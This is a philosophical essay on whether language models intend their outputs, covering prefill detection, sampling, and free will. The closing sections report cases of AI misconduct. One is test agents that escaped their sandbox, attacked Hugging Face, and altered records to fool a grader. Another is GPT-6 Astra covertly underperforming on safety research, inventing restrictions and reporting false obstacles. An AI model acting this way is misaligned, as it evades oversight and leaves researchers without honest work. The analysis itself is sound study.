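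*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026), a separate study of ten open models, found that they claimed to have intended about a quarter of the prefilled responses, counting only cases where the prefill changed whether the model refused a request. Models also have trouble recognising what influenced answers they wrote themselves. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested whether eleven leading models could tell if a user's suggestion had affected their answer, and their accuracies were between 50% and 66% on a similar scale. Training raised one small model's accuracy from 49% to 86%, so the poor results do not show that models are incapable of this.

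### How people recognise their own actions

The comparator model, an influential account of the sense of agency, explains how people usually know without thinking whether they moved their own arm. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also uses a copy of the command to predict what the movement will feel like, then compares this prediction with the sensations that arrive. The person experiences the movement as their own if the two match, and as caused by something else if they do not, perhaps because someone has pushed the arm.

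A singing cricket suppresses its response to its own chirps, and people cannot tickle themselves. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) cite these examples in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* and look for a similar distinction between self and other in language models. They gave 25 open models the same text in the assistant's turn, the user's turn or the instructions that precede a conversation. In 13 models, the internal states clearly distinguished text in the assistant's turn from the same text in the other two positions. Seven of these models could also recognise such text as their own when asked, and no model without the internal distinction could.

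The researchers then edited the mark in six models. Removing it made the models stop claiming messages from their own turn, and adding it to a user's message made them more likely to claim that message. The edits also affected behaviour when nobody asked about authorship. In a guessing game, whoever had written a certain message was supposed to choose a number for the other player to guess. Editing the mark could change whether a model chose the number or guessed it.

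The cricket's signal comes from the command that produced the chirp, whereas the model's mark depends on where the text appears in the conversation. Li and colleagues did not require the model to have written the text in its turn. A prefill therefore gets the mark automatically, even though the model didn't write it.

The surprise signal that G. and Lindsey found is closer to the comparator model, because it compares each incoming token with what the model had predicted. But even a perfect comparator would not reveal everything a person intended. Anscombe's shopper has butter on his list but picks up margarine. He feels his arm move just as his brain predicted, so his comparator detects no error, even though he has bought the wrong thing.

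### Defending a choice one did not make

People can also be mistaken about their own choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes experiments by Petter Johansson and colleagues, who asked people to choose between two faces and then secretly swapped their choice for the other face. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they often gave detailed and confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Psychologists call this choice blindness. People noticed more of the changes made to their moral and political opinions, but still only a third to a half.

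Wu tested whether the same thing happens when people judge answers from AI systems. Fifty participants chose the better of two answers and then explained their choice. On some trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected and labeled it as their choice. They noticed 9% of these 200 swaps. One participant had preferred an answer explaining why Lucifer is associated with the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

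Some people seemed to accept the swap when they explained their decision, but gave reasons that fitted their original choice. They may have partly remembered that choice without noticing the swap. Opus 4.5 similarly returned to its preference for wildflowers while accepting the manicured lawn as its earlier choice, though the two cases may have different causes.

Wu also told 15 language models that they had preferred an answer they had rejected. With their original explanation still in the conversation, nine models accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. When the conversation contained only the letter of the chosen answer, four models became significantly more likely to accept the false claim. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, so it seems to have relied heavily on reading its earlier explanation. People in the face experiment had no written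 explanation to read.

Accepting a swapped choice can have lasting effects. Wu cites studies in which people's later choices shifted towards the face they had been told they preferred, and reversing people's political answers changed how they intended to vote. Someone may come to hold an opinion because they defended it as their own. It is their opinion from then on, but that doesn't mean they chose it the first time.

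### Whether acceptance can define an intended output

Lindsey's experiment is a problem for defining an intended output as one that the system's self-monitoring accepts. That definition would let developers find out what a system had intended by asking it or by measuring the right internal signal. But in both versions of the experiment, the word "bread" appeared because Lindsey put it there, and under the definition it was an accident in one version and intended in the other.

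Even if the inserted pattern gave the model a real intention to say "bread", as a defender of the definition could argue, that intention did not produce the word. In the same way, the forgetful person's intention to skip breakfast did not make him skip it. The monitor registered a match but could not detect what had caused the word.

The monitor can also reject an answer that the model produced in the ordinary way. In G. and Lindsey's experiment, a model answered freely, and swapping its stored results afterwards made it report that the answer had been prefilled. The swap could not change how the model had produced the answer. If the model intended the answer when it wrote it, the answer was still intended after the swap, just as a deliberate act doesn't become an accident when the person's memory is later damaged.

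The definition is also unclear about which monitor it refers to. A model may react to a prefill internally and steer away from it, but then claim the text as its own when asked. Its answer may also change with the wording of the question, which should not affect whether the earlier output was intended.

We could instead define an intended output as one that the monitor would accept under normal conditions. That would exclude inserted patterns and swapped memories, but not Gemini claiming Claude's repair, since nobody had tampered with Gemini's internal states. Counting conditions as normal only when the monitor is accurate would exclude that case too, but it would make the definition circular, because an accurate monitor is one that accepts an output if and only if the system intended it. Anscombe's idea that agents know their actions without observation does not solve this problem either,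 because agents have such knowledge only if they are doing what they think they are doing.

Self-monitoring can still provide evidence. Suppose that half of a set of answers begin with a prefill, and that Opus 4.5 detects 35% of these and never disowns its own text. If it disowns an answer, we can be confident that the answer contains a prefill. If it claims the answer, the probability of a prefill is

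(0.5 × 0.65) / (0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.39

This is only slightly below the 50% we started with. If the prefills imitate the model's style so well that it detects none of them, its claim is no evidence either way and the probability stays at 50%.

A model's next actions can show more about its control than its statements about the past. In one test, Wang and colleagues wrote the start of an answer for Opus 4.5, which argued that colour-coding folders is better than labelling them and stopped mid-sentence. The model completed the sentence and then wrote, "Actually, I'd lean toward text labels". It had no control over the inserted words, whether or not it recognised them as foreign, but it corrected the direction of the answer while still writing, which is close to what Frankfurt meant by guidance.

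## A word drawn at random by a language model

In the prefill experiments, someone else inserted words that the model had not planned. In ordinary use nobody does this, but sampling is random, so it can still produce a word that the network gave a very low probability. It is then hard to say whether the model chose the word.

### One draw

Suppose a model is writing a ghost story and has reached the words "At the end of the lane stood a". To keep the numbers simple, suppose only three words can come next, each a single token.

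| Next word | Probability | Surprisal | Probability at temperature 2 | Surprisal at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| house | 0.90 | 0.15 bits | 0.70 | 0.5 bits |
| church | 0.09 | 3.5 bits | 0.22 | 2.2 bits |
| lighthouse | 0.01 | 6.6 bits | 0.07 | 3.8 bits |

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains how the draw works. In effect, the program lays the words end to end on a line from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its probability. "House" runs from 0 to 0.90, "church" from 0.90 to 0.99, and "lighthouse" from 0.99 to 1. The program then generates a number between 0 and 1 and takes the word at that point, so 0.42 gives "house" and 0.995 gives "lighthouse".

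The entropy of the draw is 0.52 bits, so a surprisal of 6.6 bits is nearly 13 times the average surprisal. Yet by the network's own probabilities, "lighthouse" should come up about 100 times in 10,000 draws, and usually between 80 and 120 times. Its complete absence would have a surprisal of 145 bits, far more than the 6.6 bits of a single appearance. If unlikely words have a combined probability of 1% at every step, a 500-token answer will contain about five of them, and fewer than one such answer in 100 will contain none. A self-monitoring process that treated every rare word as a mistake would therefore flag almost every long answer.

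The last two columns of the table show the effect of temperature. The network gives each word i a score zᵢ, and the program turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. Setting it to 2 has the same effect as taking the square root of each original probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The square roots of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 are 0.949, 0.3 and 0.1. Dividing each by their total, 1.349, gives 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. "Lighthouse" now comes up about 740 times in 10,000 draws. At a temperature of 0.5, it would come up about once in 8,000. As the temperature approaches 0, the program always takes the word with the highest score and no longer needs a random number.

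The network's scores are the same at every temperature. If the random number is 0.95, the program writes "church" at temperature 1 and "lighthouse" at temperature 2, so whoever set the temperature affected which word appeared. Another common setting keeps only the few most probable words. If it kept two, "lighthouse" could never appear. How unlikely the word was "for the model" therefore depends on whether its probability is measured before or after the program applies these settings.

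The answer also differs for someone who knows where the random numbers come from. Computers usually produce them by a fixed procedure that starts from a number called a seed. Hydari and Iqbal provide a program in which two copies of GPT-2, a small language model, start from the same seed and should write identical text. The word "lighthouse" has a surprisal of 6.6 bits for a predictor who knows only the network's probabilities, and 0 bits for one who also knows the next random number.

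### Is the random number generator part of the agent?

Abel and colleagues mentioned this question as one of the choices we must make before calling a neural network an agent. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) examines such choices for programs that learn from rewards. A program that learns to play a video game often receives a shrunken copy of the screen. We can treat the shrinking as part of the game or as the first thing the player does. The program behaves the same way under both descriptions, but the best possible strategy may differ, because a player that saw the full screen could use details that the shrinking removes.

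At one extreme, we can count the game's random number generator as part of the state that the player sees. Then nothing in the game is random, and the best strategy is that of a player who knows every outcome in advance. Jiang shows that a learner may gain nothing by copying such a player. Suppose a game ends with a choice between two doors, and playing well makes it more likely that the prize is behind the left one. Someone who can see through the doors always wins, so she has no reason to play well beforehand, and a learner who cannot see through them will learn nothing useful from watching her.

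In Jiang's games the random number generator is part of the player's surroundings, while in a language model it is part of the program that produces the words. But where we draw the system's boundary matters in a similar way. If the system is only the network, it computes the same probabilities every time but never writes a word. If it also includes the drawing step but not the generator, it writes words using numbers from outside. If it includes the generator and its seed as well, it is deterministic again.

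Jiang's example suggests that we should consider what information the system can use. The network computes its scores without access to the random number that decides the draw, and it can respond to the chosen word only once it is in the text. For the network, the draw is like the roll of someone else's die. A user who wants to know what the chatbot told her has good reason to count the random number generator as part of the system, since she receives words, not probabilities.

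Neither boundary determines whether the system controls the word. A person doesn't control a hiccup, even though it comes from inside her body, and the submarine captains controlled their turns even though they used dice. Some variation doesn't come from the generator. Hydari and Iqbal describe research showing that a server may process one user's request in a group with other people's, and that the size of the group can slightly change how the computer rounds its numbers. If two words are almost tied, the rounding can change which one comes first, even at temperature 0. A boundary that included every such influence would have to include other people's requests.

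### Whether sampling could be choosing

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models are not morally responsible for what they write. Keshet starts from the claim that responsibility requires commitment, meaning that an agent's actions express a stance it can justify or take back. For example, we can blame someone for deliberately deceiving a friend, but not normally for hurting one during an epileptic seizure.

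Keshet then claims that commitment requires the capacity to take actions as one's own and intrinsic intentionality, which means that the agent's thoughts mean something to the agent itself. If a woman thinks there is a dog in the yard, the thought means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer's reading of 22°C means something only to the people who read it, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty but not mistaken.

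Keshet next identifies this kind of agency with the free will that matters for responsibility. Such free will involves acting for reasons, controlling one's actions and regarding them as one's own. Keshet argues that language models lack free will in this sense, and so cannot be morally responsible, because they have no intrinsic intentionality and cannot regard actions as their own.

Keshet supports the claim about language models partly by arguing that randomness adds indeterminacy but not authorship, even though a model may seem to choose between alternatives because the same prompt can lead to different answers. This is right, since raising the temperature to 2 makes "lighthouse" about seven times as likely but doesn't give the model any more control over the story.

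However, although this shows that sampling is not enough for choosing, it does not show that a system that samples cannot choose. At temperature 0, which removes the randomness, the model writes "house" every time, and Keshet would still deny that it chose the word. The conclusion therefore depends entirely on the claims about meaning and commitment, not on randomness.

Keshet also says that training does not use sampling, which is true of the first stage. But in post-training, a program often samples several answers from the model, checks them, and adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. The probabilities then reflect the results of the model's earlier outputs as well as how people write. This is relevant to whether the model has goals, but it doesn't show that the words mean anything to it.

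### Meaning and commitment

Keshet's claim about meaning relies on two older arguments. John Searle argued in 1980 that a system can follow rules for manipulating symbols without understanding the symbols. Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how symbols could have their own meaning if only other symbols define them. A model trained only on text has learned how "lighthouse" relates to "sea" and "lamp", but has never come across one. Keshet adds that models that also process images or sound still seem to depend mainly on text.

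Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that words get their meaning from a connection with objects. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists. They could also recognise a postage stamp made of clear glass, because a stamp is defined mainly by its relation to payment, letters and delivery. On this view, known as conceptual role theory, a model has acquired part of the meaning of "stamp" if its internal states for these things are related in the right way. Researchers cannot tell whether this is so from the training method alone, so they have to examine the states. Piantadosi and Hill cite one such study, which found that a model trained on text had recovered important parts of how colours resemble one another.

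This makes it harder to infer what a model's states can mean from how it was trained. List reports a similar argument by Levinstein and Herrmann, who point out that a system trained only to predict words might develop something like beliefs because accurate beliefs help it predict. But Keshet requires the states to mean something to the model itself. Someone could accept that a model's states are related in the right way and still doubt that they mean anything to the model. Keshet's examples of the woman and the thermometer illustrate the difference but don't provide a test for it, so we cannot use them to determine which of the two a language model resembles more.

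Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. Keshet replies that a system's states don't become meaningful just because its outputs match a person's. But a functionalist can agree with this, because the causal role includes what happens between input and output. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that looks up every reply in an enormous table prepared in advance. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) report a consensus among philosophers that such a machine would not be intelligent, however good its replies. They argue that language models are more than Blockheads because they can flexibly combine patterns from their training to produce new text.

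Keshet has a stronger case about commitment. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another. If a person did this, we could remind her of what she said yesterday and ask her to defend it or take it back. A model that keeps no record of yesterday's conversation cannot answer for it in the same way. Models are also unreliable about which words are theirs, as when Gemini claimed Claude's repair. But Keshet goes too far in saying that a model's computation involves no self-reference, since Li and colleagues found that some models have an internal mark for their own turn.

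An agent may also act without being able to make commitments. Frankfurt's spider controls its legs, but nobody holds it responsible for where it goes. Keshet may therefore be right about moral responsibility even if language models do some things intentionally.

### Control without unpredictability

List is more open to the idea that AI systems could have free will. He requires a system to be an intentional agent, to have alternative possibilities to choose from, and to control its actions through states such as beliefs and goals. A competent adult who signs a contract normally meets all three conditions, but a sleepwalker does not.

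List thinks a predictable act can still be a choice. He dislikes alcoholic drinks and never orders them in restaurants. His friends can predict this because they know his reasons, but he still chooses what to drink. He gives a similar account of Martin Luther, who supposedly said he had to stand by his criticism of the Church. In List's view, Luther could have withdrawn it, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

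A deterministic program's complete state allows only one next step, so it is harder to see how the program could have alternatives. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. The complete state of the computer writing the ghost story includes the next random number, so only "lighthouse" can follow. If we say only that the model is writing a ghost story set in a village, all three words remain possible. A critic might object that this description merely leaves out the facts that determine the word. List replies that if the best explanation of a system treats it as an agent with a choice, the possibilities in that explanation are the ones that matter. He would not say this of a simple chess computer, because a rule that gives one move for each position explains its behaviour equally well.

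List explains control with the example of raising his arm to vote in a committee. His intention to vote "yes" controls the movement because he would not have raised his arm without that intention, and would raise it if he had the same intention in similar circumstances.

We can apply this test by supposing that the model intends to name a building. It would again write "house", "church" or "lighthouse" with this intention, and probably something else without it. The intention therefore controls whether the model names a building, but not the choice of "lighthouse", which it leads to in only one draw out of 100. As with Davidson's man at the light switch, the answer depends on how we describe what the system did.

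To decide whether an agent has free will, List and Keshet both look at whether its own reasons or goals control its actions. They agree that free will does not come from randomness or unpredictability, and that it could exist in a deterministic system. List could accept Keshet's conclusion about responsibility, because he thinks responsibility requires a capacity for moral thinking as well as free will. They disagree about what the success of the intentional stance is evidence for. Keshet, unlike List, thinks it shows only that the stance is useful for prediction.

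### Replaying a choice

Other philosophers, called libertarians (in a sense unrelated to politics), think that a free choice must be undetermined, meaning that the past and the laws of nature leave more than one outcome open. Their critics object that an undetermined choice would just be luck.

Peter van Inwagen defended this objection with a thought experiment, which Buchak sets out with invented figures in *Free Acts and Chance*. Alice has to decide whether to lie, nothing determines her decision, and she lies. God then repeatedly returns the universe to the moment before she decided and lets events run again. Alice lies in 35 of the first 100 replays, 326 of the first 1,000 and 3,076 of the first 10,000. The proportion seems to be settling at about 30%, so she apparently had a 30% chance of lying each time, including the first. Everything before the decision was the same in every replay,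 so nothing about Alice explains why she lied in some and told the truth in others, which makes her decision look like a matter of chance.

We can replay a language model's choice of a word, which nobody can do with Alice. If we restore the text of the ghost story and draw the word again with new random numbers, "lighthouse" will come up in about 1% of the replays.

Buchak argues that van Inwagen assumes part of what he is trying to prove. The proportion of heads in a series of coin tosses settles because every toss has the same fixed chance of landing heads. If free choices have no fixed chance, the proportion of lies need not settle. Alice might lie once, tell the truth 9 times, lie 90 times, tell the truth 900 times and so on, and the proportion of lies would keep swinging between about 9% and 91%. This reply may help libertarians defend human freedom, but it cannot show that a sampled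 word is free, because the program gives each word a definite probability before drawing it.

Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, defends a version of the objection that doesn't rely on the word "luck". In Shabo's example, Clara is deciding whether to accept a bet. Without telling her, scientists have put a device in her head that can scramble her deliberation and make both decisions equally likely. The device works half the time. When it fails, her own undetermined deliberation also happens to make both decisions equally likely. If the device randomises her decision, the decision doesn't seem to be up to her, even though the device is inside her skull. Shabo asks what makes the decision up to her when the device fails, since everything before the decision is then the same whether she accepts or declines.

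In *Libertarianism*, Kane (2009) begins his reply with cases where chance might make someone fail. In one, a man swings his arm at his wife's glass table, intending to break it, and undetermined events in his nerves affect how hard he hits it. If the table breaks, he cannot excuse himself by blaming chance.

Kane's main example is a businesswoman who sees an assault in an alley on her way to an important meeting. She wants to help, but she also wants to get to the meeting. Kane supposes that each desire produces noise in her brain that interferes with the other, so it is undetermined which one she will act on. Either way, she will have succeeded in something she was trying to do, for reasons she accepted at the time. Kane concludes that neither choice would be an accident.

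This is a good reply to the claim that every undetermined choice must be accidental. But if we replayed the businesswoman's decision, she would help in some replays and walk on in others, and nothing before the decision would explain the difference. Kane explains why either choice would be hers, but not what makes it up to her which one she makes.

His example of the table applies to language models more easily than that of the businesswoman. Suppose a model is trying to fix a bug and happens to draw a word that leads it to the right line of code. It can still have fixed the bug intentionally, even though chance helped. But the businesswoman's noise comes from her own competing desire, while the generator's numbers have nothing to do with houses or lighthouses. When the program draws "lighthouse", nothing in the model need have been aiming at that word already.

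### Picking and tossing a coin

People often have no reason to prefer one option to another. In their 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing", the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser say that people choose when they decide for reasons, and pick when they are strictly indifferent. A shopper facing a row of identical soup cans picks one. Ullmann-Margalit also gives the example of someone who may take one sweet from a bowl of apparently identical sweets, and would rather have a sweet than none.

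The person takes a sweet intentionally and can explain why she wanted one, but not why she took that sweet instead of the one beside it. Her act still isn't an accident, because the arbitrary step was part of how she carried out her intention.

Two friends who toss a coin to decide between restaurants leave the arbitrary step to something outside themselves. They still go to the winning restaurant intentionally, because they agreed to follow the coin, found both restaurants acceptable, and could have ignored the result. Keshet is right that a random draw is not itself a choice, but the friends made the draw part of their choice.

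Picking can matter a great deal. Someone who must open one of two doors, with no idea what is behind either, can only pick, even if her life depends on it. Ullmann-Margalit suggests that picking may underlie "what we are". Kane also thinks that undetermined choices form people's characters, but his businesswoman is torn rather than indifferent, because she has strong reasons on both sides and they do not settle the matter.

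Many of a language model's draws resemble picking, since it seldom matters whether a story says "big" or "large". Hydari and Iqbal distinguish such differences in wording from differences in action. In their invented example, an AI agent handles a customer's refund request. The network assigns a probability of 0.637 to looking up the order, 0.202 to passing the case to a human, 0.142 to asking for clarification and 0.019 to denying the request. An agent that draws its action from these probabilities would refuse about one in 50 customers in the same situation. A clerk who decided refunds by such a lottery would not be picking, because there are reasons for and against refusing a refund, and the lottery ignores them.

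The comparison with the coin toss is also imperfect because the friends decided to toss the coin themselves, whereas a model's developers or operators normally decide that it should sample. They have good reason to, since always taking the most probable word can make text repetitive. The random step is therefore part of their plan, whether or not it is also part of the model's.

A model can come closer to using a coin, as the friends do, if someone gives it a random number. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are bad at giving answers with specified probabilities on their own. A model told to say "heads" 30% of the time may say it much more or less often, even though the program draws its words at random. But powerful models can use a random seed in their instructions to produce answers with the right probabilities.

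### A plan over many words

For an ordinary draw to be part of something the model does intentionally, the model needs a counterpart to the friends' decision to go out for dinner. A plan that covers many tokens might be one. Piantadosi and Hill thought in 2022 that language models probably plan implicitly as they process text. G. and Lindsey's experiments are more direct evidence, because they suggest that a model can settle on the topic of an answer before it writes the first word. If a model has planned a story about a drowned sailor, a draw between "big" and "large" can be a way of carrying out that plan.

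Replays, which made Alice's lie look like luck, can also help us look for a plan. We could restore the story up to "stood a" and let the model finish it 100 times with different random numbers. Suppose the sailor's ghost comes home at the end of every version, while the building and most of the wording vary. The ending evidently did not depend on the draws, so the model may have been controlling it. We have no such reason to think that it was controlling the choice of building.

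A constant ending doesn't by itself show that the model was aiming at it, though. A program that added the same last paragraph to every story would pass the same test. We would also have to change something partway through the story, such as inserting a sentence in which the house burns down, and see whether the model finds another way to bring the ghost home. If it does so after many such changes, the ending works like a goal, and the model is guiding the story in roughly Frankfurt's sense.

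The word "lighthouse" may become part of the plan later, if the model goes on to give the lighthouse a keeper and a broken lamp. Similarly, a novelist might type "lighthouse" by mistake, like the idea, and intentionally keep the word and build a chapter around it. A model that writes straight through has no separate step for considering whether to keep the word, but one that drafts and revises its story does.

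If the drawn words are an instruction to deny a refund, there may be no time for this, because the program that runs the agent can carry out the instruction as soon as it is complete, before the network processes anything further. Hydari and Iqbal recommend checking an agent's actions before carrying them out. If the agent itself could compare the drawn action with its plan and cancel the action, it would have something like the friends' ability to ignore the coin.

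## AI agents that surprised their developers in 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents at OpenAI surprised their developers during a cybersecurity test. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another, but they left the test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers and anything else that would help them pass. So many agents did this over several days that it can't be explained by one unlucky draw, which might be why Hydari and Iqbal's invented agent refuses a refund.

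OpenAI's surprise does not show that the agents meant to do this. To find out, we need to know what they were trying to achieve and what they would have done in different circumstances.

### What the agents were after

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents findings from six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They report that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and that about 700 of these joined the attack. About 95% were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

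Each task asked an agent to retrieve a hidden string of characters from a piece of software by exploiting a specific weakness. Many of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents soon worked out the hidden strings by other means. But they believed that an automated grader would read the records of their work and fail them for not using the intended weakness, so they looked for ways to fool it.

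The agents were wrong about the grader. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had obtained the string, so they could have passed by submitting it. The attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

In July, OpenAI said the agents were trying to get test solutions. In August it still considered looking up solutions a main cause, but added that many agents already had the right string and carried on because of what they believed about the grader. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to find out how the grader worked. They had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model found an interest in the grader in 97 of them, in solutions or records of other attempts in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications carefully. The motives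 also overlap, because an agent might study another attempt to learn how the grader had judged it.

### Whether the agents went rogue

FBC News' *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform* (2026) attributed to OpenAI the statement that an agent "went rogue". *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) called the events a "rogue AI incident". In its August account, OpenAI called the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and traced them largely to reward hacking, or getting a good score in a way the developers did not intend. According to the headline of *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), the models did this to cheat on an evaluation.

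The agents were "rogue" in the sense that they acted without permission. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised that the attack was out of scope, but their ethical doubts rarely stopped them. Over 90% of the agents active on the message board during the attack joined it. None of the agents in the records alerted a human, and only a handful considered it.

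The word fits less well in its other sense, of an agent that has abandoned its assignment to pursue its own ends, because most of the agents were still trying to pass the test. But some did drift from their tasks. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary", and others risked failing their tasks to run experiments that could only help the group. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of training that taught agents to work together. If so, their willingness to put the group ahead of their own tasks would be an unintended result of that training.

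Calling the agents "rogue" also obscures the differences between them. Some read the messages, judged the attack unethical and declined to take part. One agent wanted to email a dataset's owner to ask for access. It first asked the group for consent, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that the email would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access).

Accounts also disagree about whom the agents were hiding from. Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, wrote that the agents had tried to cover their tracks. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in altering the records of their work, but in the cases they saw, the agents wanted to fool the automated grader, not people. The agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but the investigators found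 only rare and weak signs that they wanted to avoid human notice. The investigators caution that their search could have missed clearer examples.

### What an agent would no longer need to do

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that helps separate what an agent intended from what merely resulted from its actions. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have needed its action had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. For example, Alice intends to make her plants grow when she waters them, because she would not bother if they were certain to grow without water.

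More exactly, an agent that chooses an action intends an outcome if

value of the action ≤ value of some alternative with the outcome guaranteed

Both values are the agent's own expectations, based on what it believes and wants. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. The insurance is worth 10 to him and the garage 4, so the fire is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and leaving the garage alone is worth 0. If he were guaranteed the insurance money anyway, leaving it alone would be worth 10, which is more than 6, so he intended to get the money. If instead the destruction of Alice's car were guaranteed, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

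An agent may have several reasons for an action, none of them enough by itself. Ward and colleagues therefore allow the guarantee to cover a set of outcomes, as long as every outcome in the set is necessary. If Alice gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her tax, she can intend all three. She doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, because guaranteeing it would give her no further reason to keep the money.

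The definition covers the intention with which someone acts, not everything they do intentionally. Under it, Bob's destruction of the car is like the poisoning by the man at the pump, who foresaw the deaths but was not trying to cause them. Ward and colleagues note that lawyers also recognise indirect intent, which includes side effects the person was almost certain would follow.

We can seldom read an AI system's values and beliefs directly, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test, in which the tester guarantees the outcome and sees whether the system changes what it does. One program had learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program still ran to the end, so getting the coin had not been its reason for running there. Another program, trained with coins in many places, no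 longer ran to the end when the coin was in front of it. An observer could not have told which program was trying to get the coin from their success in the original levels.

### A means, a side effect and an accident

An agent that attacked Hugging Face only to learn how the grader worked would have had no reason to attack if someone had given it the grader's code, so it intended to learn about the grader. Gaining access to Hugging Face was a means to that end. Ward and colleagues count means as intended too, because an agent guaranteed access could have skipped the work of gaining it. In their example, a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and to stop anyone from switching it off before it has finished.

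Something similar to this experiment happened by chance during the incident. One agent, which had coordinated much of the work on fooling the grader, hoped that Hugging Face's computers were also running parts of the test. It assigned other agents to look for a connection. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. This suggests that the agent wanted access to Hugging Face mainly as a way to influence the test.

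On 4 July, before the attack, the agents used a shared service inside OpenAI so heavily that it broke down. The breakdown was a side effect, since causing it would not have given them what they wanted from the service, and they may not have foreseen it. The agents also altered the records of their work, with the side effect that the records were less reliable for the people who later investigated. If an agent altered a record only to fool the grader, it did not intend to mislead the investigators, even if it could have predicted that someone would read the record.

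Some of the surprises were accidents. One agent confused two names, posted a message as if it were another agent, and triggered an action nobody wanted. It then told the other agents it had made a mistake. The agent posted the message intentionally but did not intentionally impersonate anyone, just as Davidson's man did not intentionally alert the prowler.

Intention depends on what an agent believes, and these agents acted on the belief that they needed to fool a strict grader. The attack makes sense as a way to do that, although an observer who knew how OpenAI scored the test might conclude that it had no purpose, since it could not raise anyone's score.

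### Worse work on safety research

An aim is harder to identify when a system does less than it could. In August 2026, researchers at OpenAI noticed that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, sometimes obstructed their work on AI safety. It demanded unnecessary preparation, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. OpenAI's monitoring programs mostly missed this.

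OpenAI published a study of the problem on 4 November. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes much of it, and *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, gives further details. The researchers prepared pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. They changed only the names in the code, the comments and the documentation, so that one version looked like AI safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. They then graded the work against a checklist that the model could not see.

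Astra completed about 10% of the items in the safety versions and about 16% in the capabilities versions. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed almost no gap between the two. The researchers then removed certain runs and measured the gap again.

| Runs included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Excluding open refusals | 5 |
| Also excluding explicit decisions to withhold help | 4.7 |
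| Also excluding any expression of ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Explicit decisions to withhold help explain little of the gap, but they do occur. In one case, researchers were training a model to evade monitoring, and Astra noticed that repairing some code might help the experiment continue. It did not offer the repair or tell the researchers it was holding back. In employees' everyday use, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help silently in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests.

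The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards successful outputs. The researchers found that one automatic grader in that training sometimes scored covert underperformance higher than either refusing openly or doing the full task, and that a particular set of training examples made Astra more likely to invent restrictions. Subtracting the weight changes associated with those examples removed the gap. But further experiments did not show that either the grader or the examples had caused the behaviour, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

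### What the matched tasks show

The technical content was the same under both framings, so the comparison is good evidence that the safety framing caused Astra to do worse. It is weaker evidence about why Astra missed any particular item. Astra missed 84% of items with the capabilities framing and 90% with the safety framing. If the safety framing only ever caused additional misses, it accounts for 6 of every 90, or about 7%, so it would usually be wrong to blame the framing for a particular miss.

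Framing can also change a model's behavior without the model intending it. Karvonen and colleagues found that renaming two variables could greatly change how often a model misread a line of code, and nobody supposes it did so on purpose. Sol's results suggest that the safety versions were not simply harder, but particular words might still confuse Astra more than they confuse Sol.

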